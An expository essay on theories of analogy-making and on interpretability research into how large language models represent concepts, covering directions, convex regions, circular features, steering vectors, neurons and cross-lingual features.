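# Analogy-making and the internal representation of concepts in large language models

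## Analogy, latent space and the claim under test

Analogy-making is the ability to see that two situations share a structure although they differ in content. People use it when they explain electric current by the flow of water, or when they answer test items such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ...". Since the 1960s, computer scientists have written programs that make simple analogies. Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Nobody built a procedure for analogy into them, but they complete analogy test items and can match stories that share a plot but no subject matter.

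One explanation is that concepts have structured positions in a space inside the model, and that a relation takes the same form in that space whether the subject is novels or planets. Judging this explanation requires knowing roughly what an analogy is and what happens inside a language model between the question and the answer.

### Why the sun maps to the nucleus

The standard example compares Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom to the solar system. Anyone who follows the comparison pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, even though the sun is yellow, hot and enormous and the nucleus is none of these. The sun attracts the planets and they revolve around it, and the nucleus and the electrons are related in the same way.

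In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner turned this observation into rules. She writes knowledge about a domain as statements that apply a predicate to one or more objects. A predicate with one object is an attribute, as in YELLOW(sun). A predicate with two or more is a relation, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). Higher-order relations connect whole statements, as when the sun attracting the planet CAUSES the planet to revolve around the sun. The familiar domain that supplies the knowledge is the source (Gentner calls it the "base"), and the domain that receives it is the target. To interpret an analogy, a person pairs the objects of the source with those of the target, drops the attributes and tries to keep the relations.

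Not every relation survives. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter than a planet, and the two statements have the same form, but only the one about mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by what she calls the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. In the solar system distance, attraction, revolution and mass constrain one another, as the equations of motion make plain:

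F = G·m₁·m₂ / R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂

Here F is the gravitational force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, a₁ and a₂ are their accelerations, R is the distance between them, and G is the gravitational constant. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would have to revolve around it. The equation does not include temperature, so a person with even a vague grasp of the system does not carry it over into the analogy. In the atom, electric charge replaces mass in the expression for the force, and the rest of the pattern stays the same.

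These rules depend only on the form of the statements, not their subject. In Gentner's arithmetic example, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is just as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine implements the theory. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) explain in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that it keeps only matchings in which each item of the source goes with at most one item of the target, and in which two relations match only if the things they relate also match. Such a matching is called a structural alignment. The program then copies into the target any statement that connects to the matched system and that the target lacks. These inferences are guesses, and a good alignment can yield a false one. In *The Computational Modeling of Analogy-Making*, Robert French (2002)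 describes his first visit to a European bathroom, in 1973. He matched the sink to an American sink and the tub to an American tub, and wrongly concluded that the remaining porcelain fixture, a bidet, must be the toilet.

The sun and the nucleus have relational similarity but lack surface similarity, which is an overlap in attributes such as colour and size. A sunflower resembles the sun only on the surface, while a distant star system resembles ours in both ways. Gentner treats the difference between analogy and plain likeness as a matter of degree, and *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* (Gentner and Markman, 1997) suggests that people use the same alignment process for both. An analogy is near when its two domains also look alike on the surface, as with two English novelists and their books, and far when the domains share little beyond their relations, as with planets and electrons.

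Far analogies test reasoning better than near ones, because a solver can often get a near analogy right from surface resemblance alone. People also rely on surface resemblance. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reviews a study by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to construct a persuasive analogy for scenarios that paralleled the plots of popular films they had seen. Seventy percent used the film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, and 30 percent did when the surface resemblance was low.

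### Perceiving a situation and mapping it

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected mainly that programmers write by hand the descriptions that the Structure-Mapping Engine uses, so the work of making sense of a raw situation is done before the program starts. French later raised the same concern about the description of the atom. Gravity acts between the nucleus and the electron, as electrical force does, and he wrote that it is hard to know what the program would have concluded if the description had mentioned both.

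The main proponent of the rival view is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He and his co-authors hold that perceiving a situation is inseparable, "even in principle", from the rest of thought, including mapping that situation onto another. Copycat, the program he developed with Melanie Mitchell, makes analogies between strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, the task is to make the same change to *iijjkk*. A solver who sees six letters will change the last one and answer *iijjkl*, while one who sees three pairs will answer *iijjll*, and the pairs stand out because of the comparison with *abc*. Copycat builds its description of the strings while it matches them, and each process keeps influencing the other. Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* accordingly defines analogy-making as a kind of perception in which different things appear as the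 same at some abstract level.

Hofstadter goes further in *Presidential Lectures*, describing a concept as "a package of analogies". His example is the word "shadow". A desert can lie in the rain shadow of a mountain range, a tree can leave a snow shadow beneath it, and a young swimmer can compete in the shadow of a mother who went to the Olympics. Hofstadter calls the domain of such a word a blurry region in semantic space. If he is right, recognising a shadow already involves making an analogy, and there is no clearly defined set of concepts for a mapping rule to work on.

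Forbus and colleagues agree that perception and analogy interact but deny that this makes them a single process. They note that the descriptions they give their Structure-Mapping Engine contain irrelevant and misleading statements as well as useful ones, and that other programs wrote some of those descriptions. One larger system, PHINEAS, starts from the temperature changes that follow when a hot brick is put into cold water, with no theory of heat to explain them. It finds a stored case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, uses the engine to align the two cases, and proposes a new process in which temperature plays the role that pressure played. It must then work out missing details, such as what corresponds to the liquid. PHINEAS therefore alternates between description and mapping, using separate modules. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody could ever separate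 the two, but a weaker one about human minds, and PHINEAS still begins from a qualitative description that it did not produce.

Language models change the terms of this dispute because they receive text rather than ready-made predicates. They have to form any description they use during the same computation that produces the answer, which is closer to Hofstadter's picture than to a program given a ready-made diagram of the atom. Researchers can investigate whether that computation includes something like a separate mapping step by examining the model's internals.

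### From text to a point in space

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the transformer, the standard design for these models, by following a single token through it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. At first, apart from a marker of position, the list for "bank" is the same in every sentence. The list then passes through a stack of layers that add to it. In each layer, attention heads working side by side bring in information from earlier tokens. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came before "bank", the heads shift its numbers towards the meaning "side of a river". After each round of attention, a small network transforms the list. At the end of the stack, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token that could come next.

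An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, the thousands of numbers in an activation fix a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the latent space of that layer. Distance and direction work there much as they do in a room. Activations for different cats lie near one another because cats score high on many of the same properties, so these activations form a region. Many researchers also hold that models encode concepts as directions in this space, a view called the linear representation hypothesis.

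Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern all of these operations, and in ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. A model can still pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, after "hot, cold; tall, short; early", it will continue with "late". Since the weights have not changed, whatever the model took from the examples must be in its activations, which is a good reason to search for analogies there.

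The idea of analogy as geometry predates large language models. Gentner recounts that in 1973 Rumelhart and Abrahamsen treated analogy as a mapping between mental spaces and found that people preserve relative position. For example, people complete "horse is to donkey as wolf is to" with "fox", because the fox's position relative to the wolf matches the donkey's position relative to the horse. Gentner and Clement later compared a multidimensional-space account of metaphor with structure-mapping and two other theories. French observes that symbolic programs represent relations among objects well but struggle with relations that are similar without being identical, while networks with distributed representations capture some similarity almost automatically. A latent space clearly represents similarity, but it is less clear how positions in that space distinguish the roles in a relation, such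 as the body that attracts and the body that revolves.

### What the tests can prove

Researchers cannot read an activation by eye. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to see whether it can recover some piece of information. Beckmann and Queloz mention work with probes that found longitude and latitude in the activations of Meta's Llama-2 model. If a probe succeeds on texts it was not trained on, the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read. That does not prove that the model uses it. The activation for *1984* may well hold the novel's publication year, and a probe could extract it, while the model finds the author without it. A probe's failure also proves little, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe.

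A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, but sparse autoencoders can also find concepts that nobody specified in advance. Models appear to store far more concepts than a layer has neurons by letting directions overlap slightly, so one neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to undo this overlap. It expands an activation into a much longer list of features and rebuilds the original from them, while a penalty during training keeps nearly all the features at or near zero. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most. Specialists still dispute whether these features are the model's own. Beckmann and Queloz list cases in which features failed to generalise to new data, split in ways that did not match the model's actual features, or captured statistical accidents. Even when a feature responds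 to the right texts, this is only a sign that the information is present in the activations.

Under the standard that Beckmann and Queloz take from recent philosophical work, a representation must also play a causal role in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Testing for this requires interfering with the model while it runs.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the researcher has saved the model's activations from when it answered the question about *1984*. The researcher then asks the same question about *Dracula*, whose author is Bram Stoker, but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. If the model now answers "George Orwell", the saved activation carried information that affects which author the model names. The experiment shows where that information is but much less about what it is,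 because the copied activation contains everything that differs between the two prompts, including the book's title and any relation between the book and its author. If the answer stays the same, the researcher still cannot rule out the activation, because another component may carry the same information.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses the feature. The experiment shows that the feature can drive the output, but ordinary text never raises it to ten times its maximum, so it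 is less clear how much the feature affects the output at ordinary strength.

### Four premises

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), by Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, gives a very exact version of the geometric account of analogy. They trained small transformers on invented facts about two sets of entities with the same pattern of relations, then asked for counterparts across the sets that the training data had left out. In models that learned to answer, the internal representations of the two sets had matching arrangements, and the model got from an entity to its counterpart by adding roughly the same vector each time. They report similar signs in pretrained language models. Unlike planets and electrons, the invented sets match perfectly by design, down to the labels on their relations.

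For language models in general, the claim consists of four premises, and each can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. Concepts have stable places in latent space. The activations for a concept fall in the same region, or along the same direction, from one sentence to the next.
2. Relations have a reusable form there. Whatever links *Persuasion* to Jane Austen in the space also links *1984* to George Orwell.
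3. These forms line up across distant domains, so that the relation between planet and sun matches the relation between electron and nucleus.
4. The model uses that alignment when it answers.

Hofstadter's examples of shadows challenge the idea that a concept has a stable place in latent space. If one word covers deserts, snow and Olympic mothers, its activations may have no single location, or may occupy a region so large that it explains little. The analogy between the atom and the solar system raises a different problem. Physics teachers have used it for generations, so a model trained on their textbooks could pair the sun with the nucleus from memory, whatever the geometry of its latent space. Gentner reports a similar suspicion that GPT-3, an early large language model, scored well on analogy problems because the answers were in its training data. Probes and sparse autoencoders can help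 establish that the geometry exists. To show that the model relies on it, a researcher has to disturb the alignment while changing as little else as possible, and check whether the model then gets the analogies wrong.

Whether a reasoner can report how it reached an answer is a separate question. When asked why it answered "George Orwell", a model generates an explanation that the pattern runs from book to author. It generates this explanation token by token, like any other text, so the explanation may describe the computation correctly or may only be plausible. Human reports raise a similar doubt. French tells his bathroom story almost thirty years after the event, with stages of analogy such as "recognition" and "transfer" marked in brackets. The labels fit the story well, but nobody can tell from it whether his mind went through those stages in 1973.

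## Concepts as directions, regions and curves

Researchers have proposed that a concept has a stable place in latent space as a point, a region, a direction or a curve. These proposals lead to different predictions about which borderline items fall under the concept and what happens when someone steers a model towards it.

### The candidate shapes

In the definitions below, h is an activation and w is a fixed vector with the same number of entries. Their dot product, w·h, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it grows as h moves further in the direction of w.

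| Shape | Condition on the activation h | What it could stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Point | h = p, for one fixed p | the average activation for "Tuesday" |
| Direction | no boundary; w·h gives the degree | how positive a film review is |
| Half-space | w·h ≥ τ, for a fixed threshold τ | having feathers |
| Convex region | if a and b are in the region, so is every point on the straight line between them | birds |
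| Curve | h = c(t), where the number t varies continuously | the time of year |

A manifold generalises the curve. Locating a point on a manifold may take more than one number, such as latitude and longitude on the surface of a globe.

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It is convex, and so is the overlap of any number of half-spaces. Suppose a and b both satisfy w·h ≥ τ. A point between them has the form ta + (1−t)b, with t between 0 and 1, and its dot product with w is t(w·a) + (1−t)(w·b). Since w·a and w·b are both at least τ, so is this weighted average.

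In a latent space with only two dimensions, the first coordinate could measure how strongly the model associates an animal with feathers, and the second how strongly it associates the animal with flight. If the threshold for each is 1, the half-spaces for feathers and flight overlap in the upper right-hand corner, which is the region for flying birds. An eagle at (3, 3) and a wren at (1.5, 1.5) are inside this region, while a penguin at (4, 0) and a bat at (0, 4) are outside it.

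Now suppose the model represents flying birds by the single direction (1, 1). The dot products are 6 for the eagle, 3 for the wren, and 4 for both the penguin and the bat. The penguin scores higher than the wren, so any threshold that includes the wren also includes the penguin. This happens because the dot product adds the two coordinates, which lets a high value for feathers make up for a lack of flight, as the region does not.

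A direction also has no upper limit. Water is lukewarm only between two temperatures, so adding too much of a vector that steers a description from cold towards lukewarm will push it past lukewarm to hot.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that models encode concepts as directions became popular through a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They adopt a later distinction between a strong version of the claim, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. A feature here is any property or relation that a researcher tries to measure in the model's activations or to change by altering those activations.

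Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch made the hypothesis more precise in 2024. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as gender in "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", and separate three claims: that the differences between the paired words all lie in one subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

The reason to expect directions is easiest to see at the model's last step. There the probability of the next token y after a text x follows the rule

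P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation for the text, γ(y) is a vector that the model stores for the token, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Comparing two tokens gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If a researcher adds αv to λ(x), the right-hand side changes by α times v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), whatever the text was. So v works as a gender vector if that dot product is positive for "queen" and "king" and for other such pairs, and zero for pairs like "king" and the French "roi", which differ only in language. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, restates the condition in terms of probabilities. Adding any positive multiple of the vector must make the attribute more likely without changing the probability of any attribute that is "causally separable" from it, meaning one that can vary independently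 of it, as language can of gender.

Park, Choe and Veitch also had to decide what counts as a right angle. Multiplying all the token vectors by a matrix and all the final activations by its transposed inverse would change the angles between the activations but preserve every dot product, and therefore every prediction. They therefore chose coordinates in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and showed that these coordinates unify their three claims. In Meta's Llama-2 7B, they found directions for gender, plurals, English-to-French translation and the step from a country to its capital, but none for the part-to-whole relation.

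The proof covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. In experiments on sentiment, probes and steering vectors worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end, so researchers who cite the proof to justify steering in the middle layers are applying it beyond what it covers. The definition also requires pairs, such as "king" and "queen", but the Golden Gate Bridge, for which Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature, has no obvious counterpart.

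### Categories as regions

In a 2025 paper, Park and colleagues extended the account to categories such as "animal", which also have no natural counterpart. They represent each category as a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a triangle or a pyramid. They also proposed that in a hierarchy, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", so that making a text more likely to mention an animal does not by itself favour mammals over birds.

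The measured angles were close to 90 degrees, but nearly right angles are common in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which puts them within about a degree of perpendicular. Golechha and Nandi raised this objection, and Lee and colleagues apply it to the comparison with random vectors. If a random vector r replaces "animal", then (mammal − r)·r equals mammal·r − r·r. The first term is close to zero and the second is not, so the random case fails the perpendicularity test for a trivial reason. The near-zero result for real categories still requires the mammal vector to contain the animal vector, but some overlap is expected when many of the words used to estimate "animal" are names of mammals.

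The idea that categories are regions is older than language models. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. Convexity means that if two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. This makes concepts easier to learn, because a learner can fill in the area between a few examples.

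Convexity also follows from a simple theory of classification, in which a person remembers one typical example of each colour and assigns every new shade to the colour with the nearest example. The boundary between two colours is then a flat surface halfway between their examples, so the region for each colour is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex.

Many classes that a person can describe are not convex. "Animals other than flying birds" is not, because the point halfway between the penguin and the bat in the example above is (2, 2), a flying bird. Gärdenfors can accept that, since few people would call this class a natural concept. Hofstadter's "shadow" is a harder case for him, because if a rain shadow and the shadow of an Olympic mother fall in one convex region, everything between them must also be a shadow.

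Lenka Tětková and colleagues tested convexity in neural networks in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025). In one test, they took two items of the same class and checked how often the network assigned points on the straight line between them to that class. In another, they replaced the straight line with the shortest path through neighbouring data points, which allows for a curved space. They found approximate convexity in networks for text, images, sound, human movement and medical scans. Further training on a classification task usually increased convexity, and the convexity of a class before that training helped to predict how well the network would do afterwards.

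Convexity in the last layer of a classifier proves little. The network picks the class with the highest score, and each score is a dot product plus a constant, so the region where a class scores highest is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. Convexity in earlier layers is more interesting because the design doesn't guarantee it.

### Meets and joins

Xiong's lattice hypothesis, published in March 2026, builds regions out of directions. It borrows from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept by a set of objects and a set of attributes. The objects are all those that have every attribute in the set, and the attributes are all those that every object in the set shares. Adding "can hunt" to the attributes of "bird" leaves fewer objects, including eagles, so the narrower concept sits below "bird" in an ordering. This ordering is a lattice because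 any two concepts have a broadest common subconcept, called their meet, and a narrowest common superconcept, called their join.

In latent space, Xiong gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, so that a concept is an intersection of half-spaces, like the corner for flying birds. Real activations seldom separate cleanly, so the boundary is graded. The degree to which an object has an attribute is

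σ(α(v·d − τ))

where v is the object's vector, d is the attribute's direction, τ is the threshold, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An object exactly on the boundary has the attribute to degree one half, and α sets how steeply the degree rises on either side.

Xiong proves that attributes of this kind always produce a lattice. The proof requires only a table of which objects have which attributes, and any set of directions and thresholds, even a random one, yields such a table. The hypothesis must therefore be judged by the experiments, which test whether the directions in real models yield the right table.

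The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and five groups of concepts from WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a dog is a kind of animal. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the attributes and marked which objects had them. Xiong averaged the activations for each object's synonyms, estimated a direction and a threshold for each attribute, and used them to predict which objects had it. The predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of true cases found. In Google's Gemma-7B, the method scored 83.2 percent for animals and 71.4 percent for events, while random directions scored between 45 and 48 percent.

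Identifying which concepts are subtypes of others was harder. The best score was 77.1 percent, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B. For plants in Mistral-7B, the method scored 57.1 percent, below the 60.5 percent scored by a baseline that averages activations.

The meets and joins are less convincing than the attributes. The join of "sparrow" and "robin" ranks "avian" and "songbird" highest, which is about right. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" ranks "horse", "pony" and "stallion" highest. Xiong calls such lists refined intersections, but the meet should contain only things that are both horses and zebras, and a pony is not a zebra. On 200 pairs in each group, Xiong's method ranks the correct answers higher than a similarity baseline does. Even so, lists like the one for "horse" and "zebra" look more like words close to the two inputs than like the overlap of two categories.

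The formula for deciding whether one concept includes another may be part of the problem. It takes a weighted average over the attributes, so a strong attribute can partly make up for a missing one, as feathers did for the penguin. Xiong also never intervenes on the models, so the results show that a researcher can recover much of a hierarchy from the activations, but not that the models use it.

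### Days on a circle, and vectors that fail to steer

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues found that the activations for the days of the week form a circle, in order, in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, as do those for the months. Neither a single direction nor a set of separate regions describes this structure well. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), Yao, Li and Liu cite it as an example of a model computing with a two-dimensional structure, for which no single direction is enough.

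When the days of the week lie on a circle, moving to the next day is a rotation, which adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce. For example, if the seven days are equally spaced in order around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at about 51 degrees, the step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding the same vector gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and closer to Thursday than to Friday.

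Regions describe the days of the week better than directions do. The area nearest to each day is a wedge between two straight lines through the centre of the circle, so it is convex. A model could therefore recognise Tuesday with a couple of thresholds. But the wedges alone do not explain how the model gets from Thursday to Friday, which also depends on the order of the days around the circle.

Lee and colleagues list other curved cases: spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and for the elements of the periodic table, and concentric rings for a token's position in an older kind of network. One well-established case is enough to refute the strong version of the hypothesis, at least if a direction has to be a single line. Yao and colleagues also count a plane as linear, so on their reading a circle of days in a plane is compatible with linearity.

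Steering also fails for concepts with no obvious circular structure. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for a range of behaviours. The effect of a given vector varied widely from prompt to prompt, and for some concepts it shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on a substantial share of prompts. Some apparent successes depended on incidental features of the test, such as which letter labelled the answer. Several vectors stopped working when the researchers reworded the prompt in reasonable ways.

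Such a failure can have several causes. The concept may lie on a curve, so that the right step depends on the starting point. It may be a bounded region that the vector overshoots. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or estimated the vector from examples that differed in something besides the concept. A single word may also correspond to several features in the model. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to vary the starting point and the size of the step separately, since a single average success rate hides the effects of both.

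### One hypothesis or several

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is consistent with all of these cases, because it is only the claim that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues think this makes it a poor hypothesis, since no counterexample can refute it and success with one feature does not carry over to the next. Models also keep changing, so interpretability researchers may well face a new model with a different latent space, whereas physicists gather evidence for a law in the same universe.

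Even a clear failure of a linear probe can be hard to interpret, because a defender of the hypothesis can always say that the probe targeted the wrong feature. Researchers trained a small transformer on the moves of the board game Othello and then used linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When the researchers instead probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent in a middle layer. The model did have a linear code for the board, but in terms that the researchers had not thought of at first.

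Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should specify in advance the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature and the test data. "Llama-2 represents gender linearly" then becomes a falsifiable claim about, say, the final layer of the 7B model and a particular list of masculine and feminine nouns. But confirming such a narrow claim provides very little support for anything broader, including the general hypothesis of linear representation, which much work assumes. Lee and colleagues found that a large share of the papers they surveyed use that hypothesis mainly to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors.

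Yao and colleagues object that people who call a concept linear mean different mathematical things by it. For example, a steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a single number. Computers store both as lists of the same length, and researchers often compare them by the angle between them.

Suppose an activation is (2, 3) and the vector (1, 1) serves as both probe and steering vector, so the probe gives 5. If we double the second number in every activation and adjust the later weights to compensate, the model still computes exactly the same function, but the activation becomes (2, 6). The steering vector must then become (1, 2) to have the same effect, and the probe must become (1, 0.5) to still give 5. The two vectors, which were identical, now point about 37 degrees apart.

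Transformers allow this kind of rewriting in some places. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to use by taking dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and in the standard design a change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. Angles measured among these vectors therefore depend on how the model is written down and give no information about what it computes. This particular rewriting does not affect the main list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, so the objection does not apply to angles measured there.

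Yao and colleagues want researchers who make a claim about a representation to specify which changes of coordinates only redescribe it, what kind of object the claim is about, how they obtained that object, and what is true of it. Their example is work on refusals by Arditi and colleagues, who estimated one vector from the difference between two sets of activations. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at its original length and, separately, erased whatever part of an activation lay along it. Both operations worked, but they support different claims, because adding the vector depends on its length and erasing depends only on its direction.

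Some results about concepts depend less than others on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the latent space keeps straight lines straight, so a convex region remains convex. The days of the week also stay in a plane and in the same order, although their circle becomes an ellipse. Stretching does not preserve the right angle between the vector for "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal", so anyone who reports that angle has to justify the choice of coordinates.

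### What a single neuron contributes

A direction in latent space usually involves many of the numbers in an activation, which for years seemed to make individual neurons uninformative. A neuron here is one unit of the small network that follows attention in each layer. It computes a single number from the activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The neuron responds strongly only when the activation is past some boundary, so its input side behaves roughly like a half-space, while its output side contributes a direction.

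Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which the directions that represent features overlap. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this overlap. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate is then nonzero for all three features, so a neuron that carried it would be polysemantic. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so each feature interferes with the others. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together, and a threshold at zero removes it when only one is active.

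Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Two features with perpendicular directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) fit into two dimensions, yet both neurons respond to both features because the directions do not line up with the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with more than enough dimensions for their features.

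Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a single neuron adds to the model's computation, whereas most earlier work examined which texts make it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. This single effect is hard to see from the texts that activate the neuron, which look like a jumble. An automatically written description of those texts does not mention John.

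Their main result is that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, not of neurons, and it covers only what the neuron adds at that moment. A neuron that fires on unrelated texts does not count toward the 1 percent if it adds the same thing each time. The result is therefore compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to a mixture of inputs.

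Whether a neuron is polysemantic also depends on what counts as one concept. The hacker's tool and the evangelist share little besides a name, so a reader interested in concepts rather than words might count them as two. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the label "polysemantic" can depend on such choices. The team, at the AI company Goodfire, studied neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by tracing what drives each one and which later neurons use its output. Most had a single role, or one role whose effects far outweighed those of the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. The weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, therefore also seem to matter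 least.

Nick Cammarata, one of their co-authors, goes further and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, which would also explain why it responds to foxes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas his 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7 percent. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the jump in interpretability since then is not based on a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single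 meaning is too loose, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports.

Nanda has a point about the cat and the car, because a sufficiently general description can unify almost any pair of inputs. A V-shaped outline is a good explanation only because it predicts new cases. Tigges and colleagues apply that test to language. Given one of their descriptions, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart.

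Superposition does occur when a network is short of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines a narrow "student" network with 2,560 neurons that learned to imitate a "teacher" network. About 9 percent of the teacher's neurons had a direct match in the student. Another 7 percent had no match, but the student still represented their information, less accurately, across several neurons.

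The claim that concepts are spread across neurons thus combines two ideas, and one can be true without the other. The first is that each neuron mixes many concepts, but the new results are evidence against this for most strong activations. The second is that each concept involves many neurons, and Shone and Dunlap support the older view on this point. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to that fact. They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that holds up, researchers can compare a concept's directions in different layers more safely than the field had assumed. Switching off a single neuron will still rarely show whether a model relies on a concept, because the other neurons can usually supply the answer.

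## The same concept across languages and models

If concepts have stable places in latent space, a concept should keep its place when the wording or the language around it changes. This is a weaker condition than analogy, which requires connecting different concepts, such as the sun and the nucleus when comparing the solar system to an atom. A model could store "sun" and the French "soleil", which name the same concept, at exactly the same point, and do the same for every other pair of translations, without connecting the sun to the nucleus.

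The weaker condition still matters, because a relation can hardly have a reusable form if the representations of the things it relates keep changing. Some representations do change with context. Over a few turns of conversation, a model can start to represent a statement as factual when it represented the same statement as non-factual at the start. Other representations persist across large changes of format. Examples include the concept vectors that researchers build by summing the outputs of attention heads, and a feature that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and is also active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation.

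### "The opposite of small"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They used features much like those of a sparse autoencoder and traced which features influenced which as the model produced its answer.

The features for small size and for opposites were largely the same in English, French and Chinese, and together they activated features for "large". In parallel, other features tracked the language of the prompt, using cues such as the opening quotation mark, and combined with the features for "large" to produce the right word in that language.

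The researchers then swapped one part at a time. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the original prompt's language. When they replaced the features that tracked the language, the model switched languages but still gave the opposite of "small".

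Features from an English prompt also work in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that they are not specific to English. But the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in their original prompt, so this experiment has the same weakness as the Golden Gate Bridge one. The overlap between languages is also only partial. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential features in all three. The shared features for "large" also often promote the English word more strongly than the French or Chinese one.

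The step from "small" to "large" is the closest to analogy because the model applies a relation in it. The antonym features seem to produce this step partly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the researchers' method could not trace.

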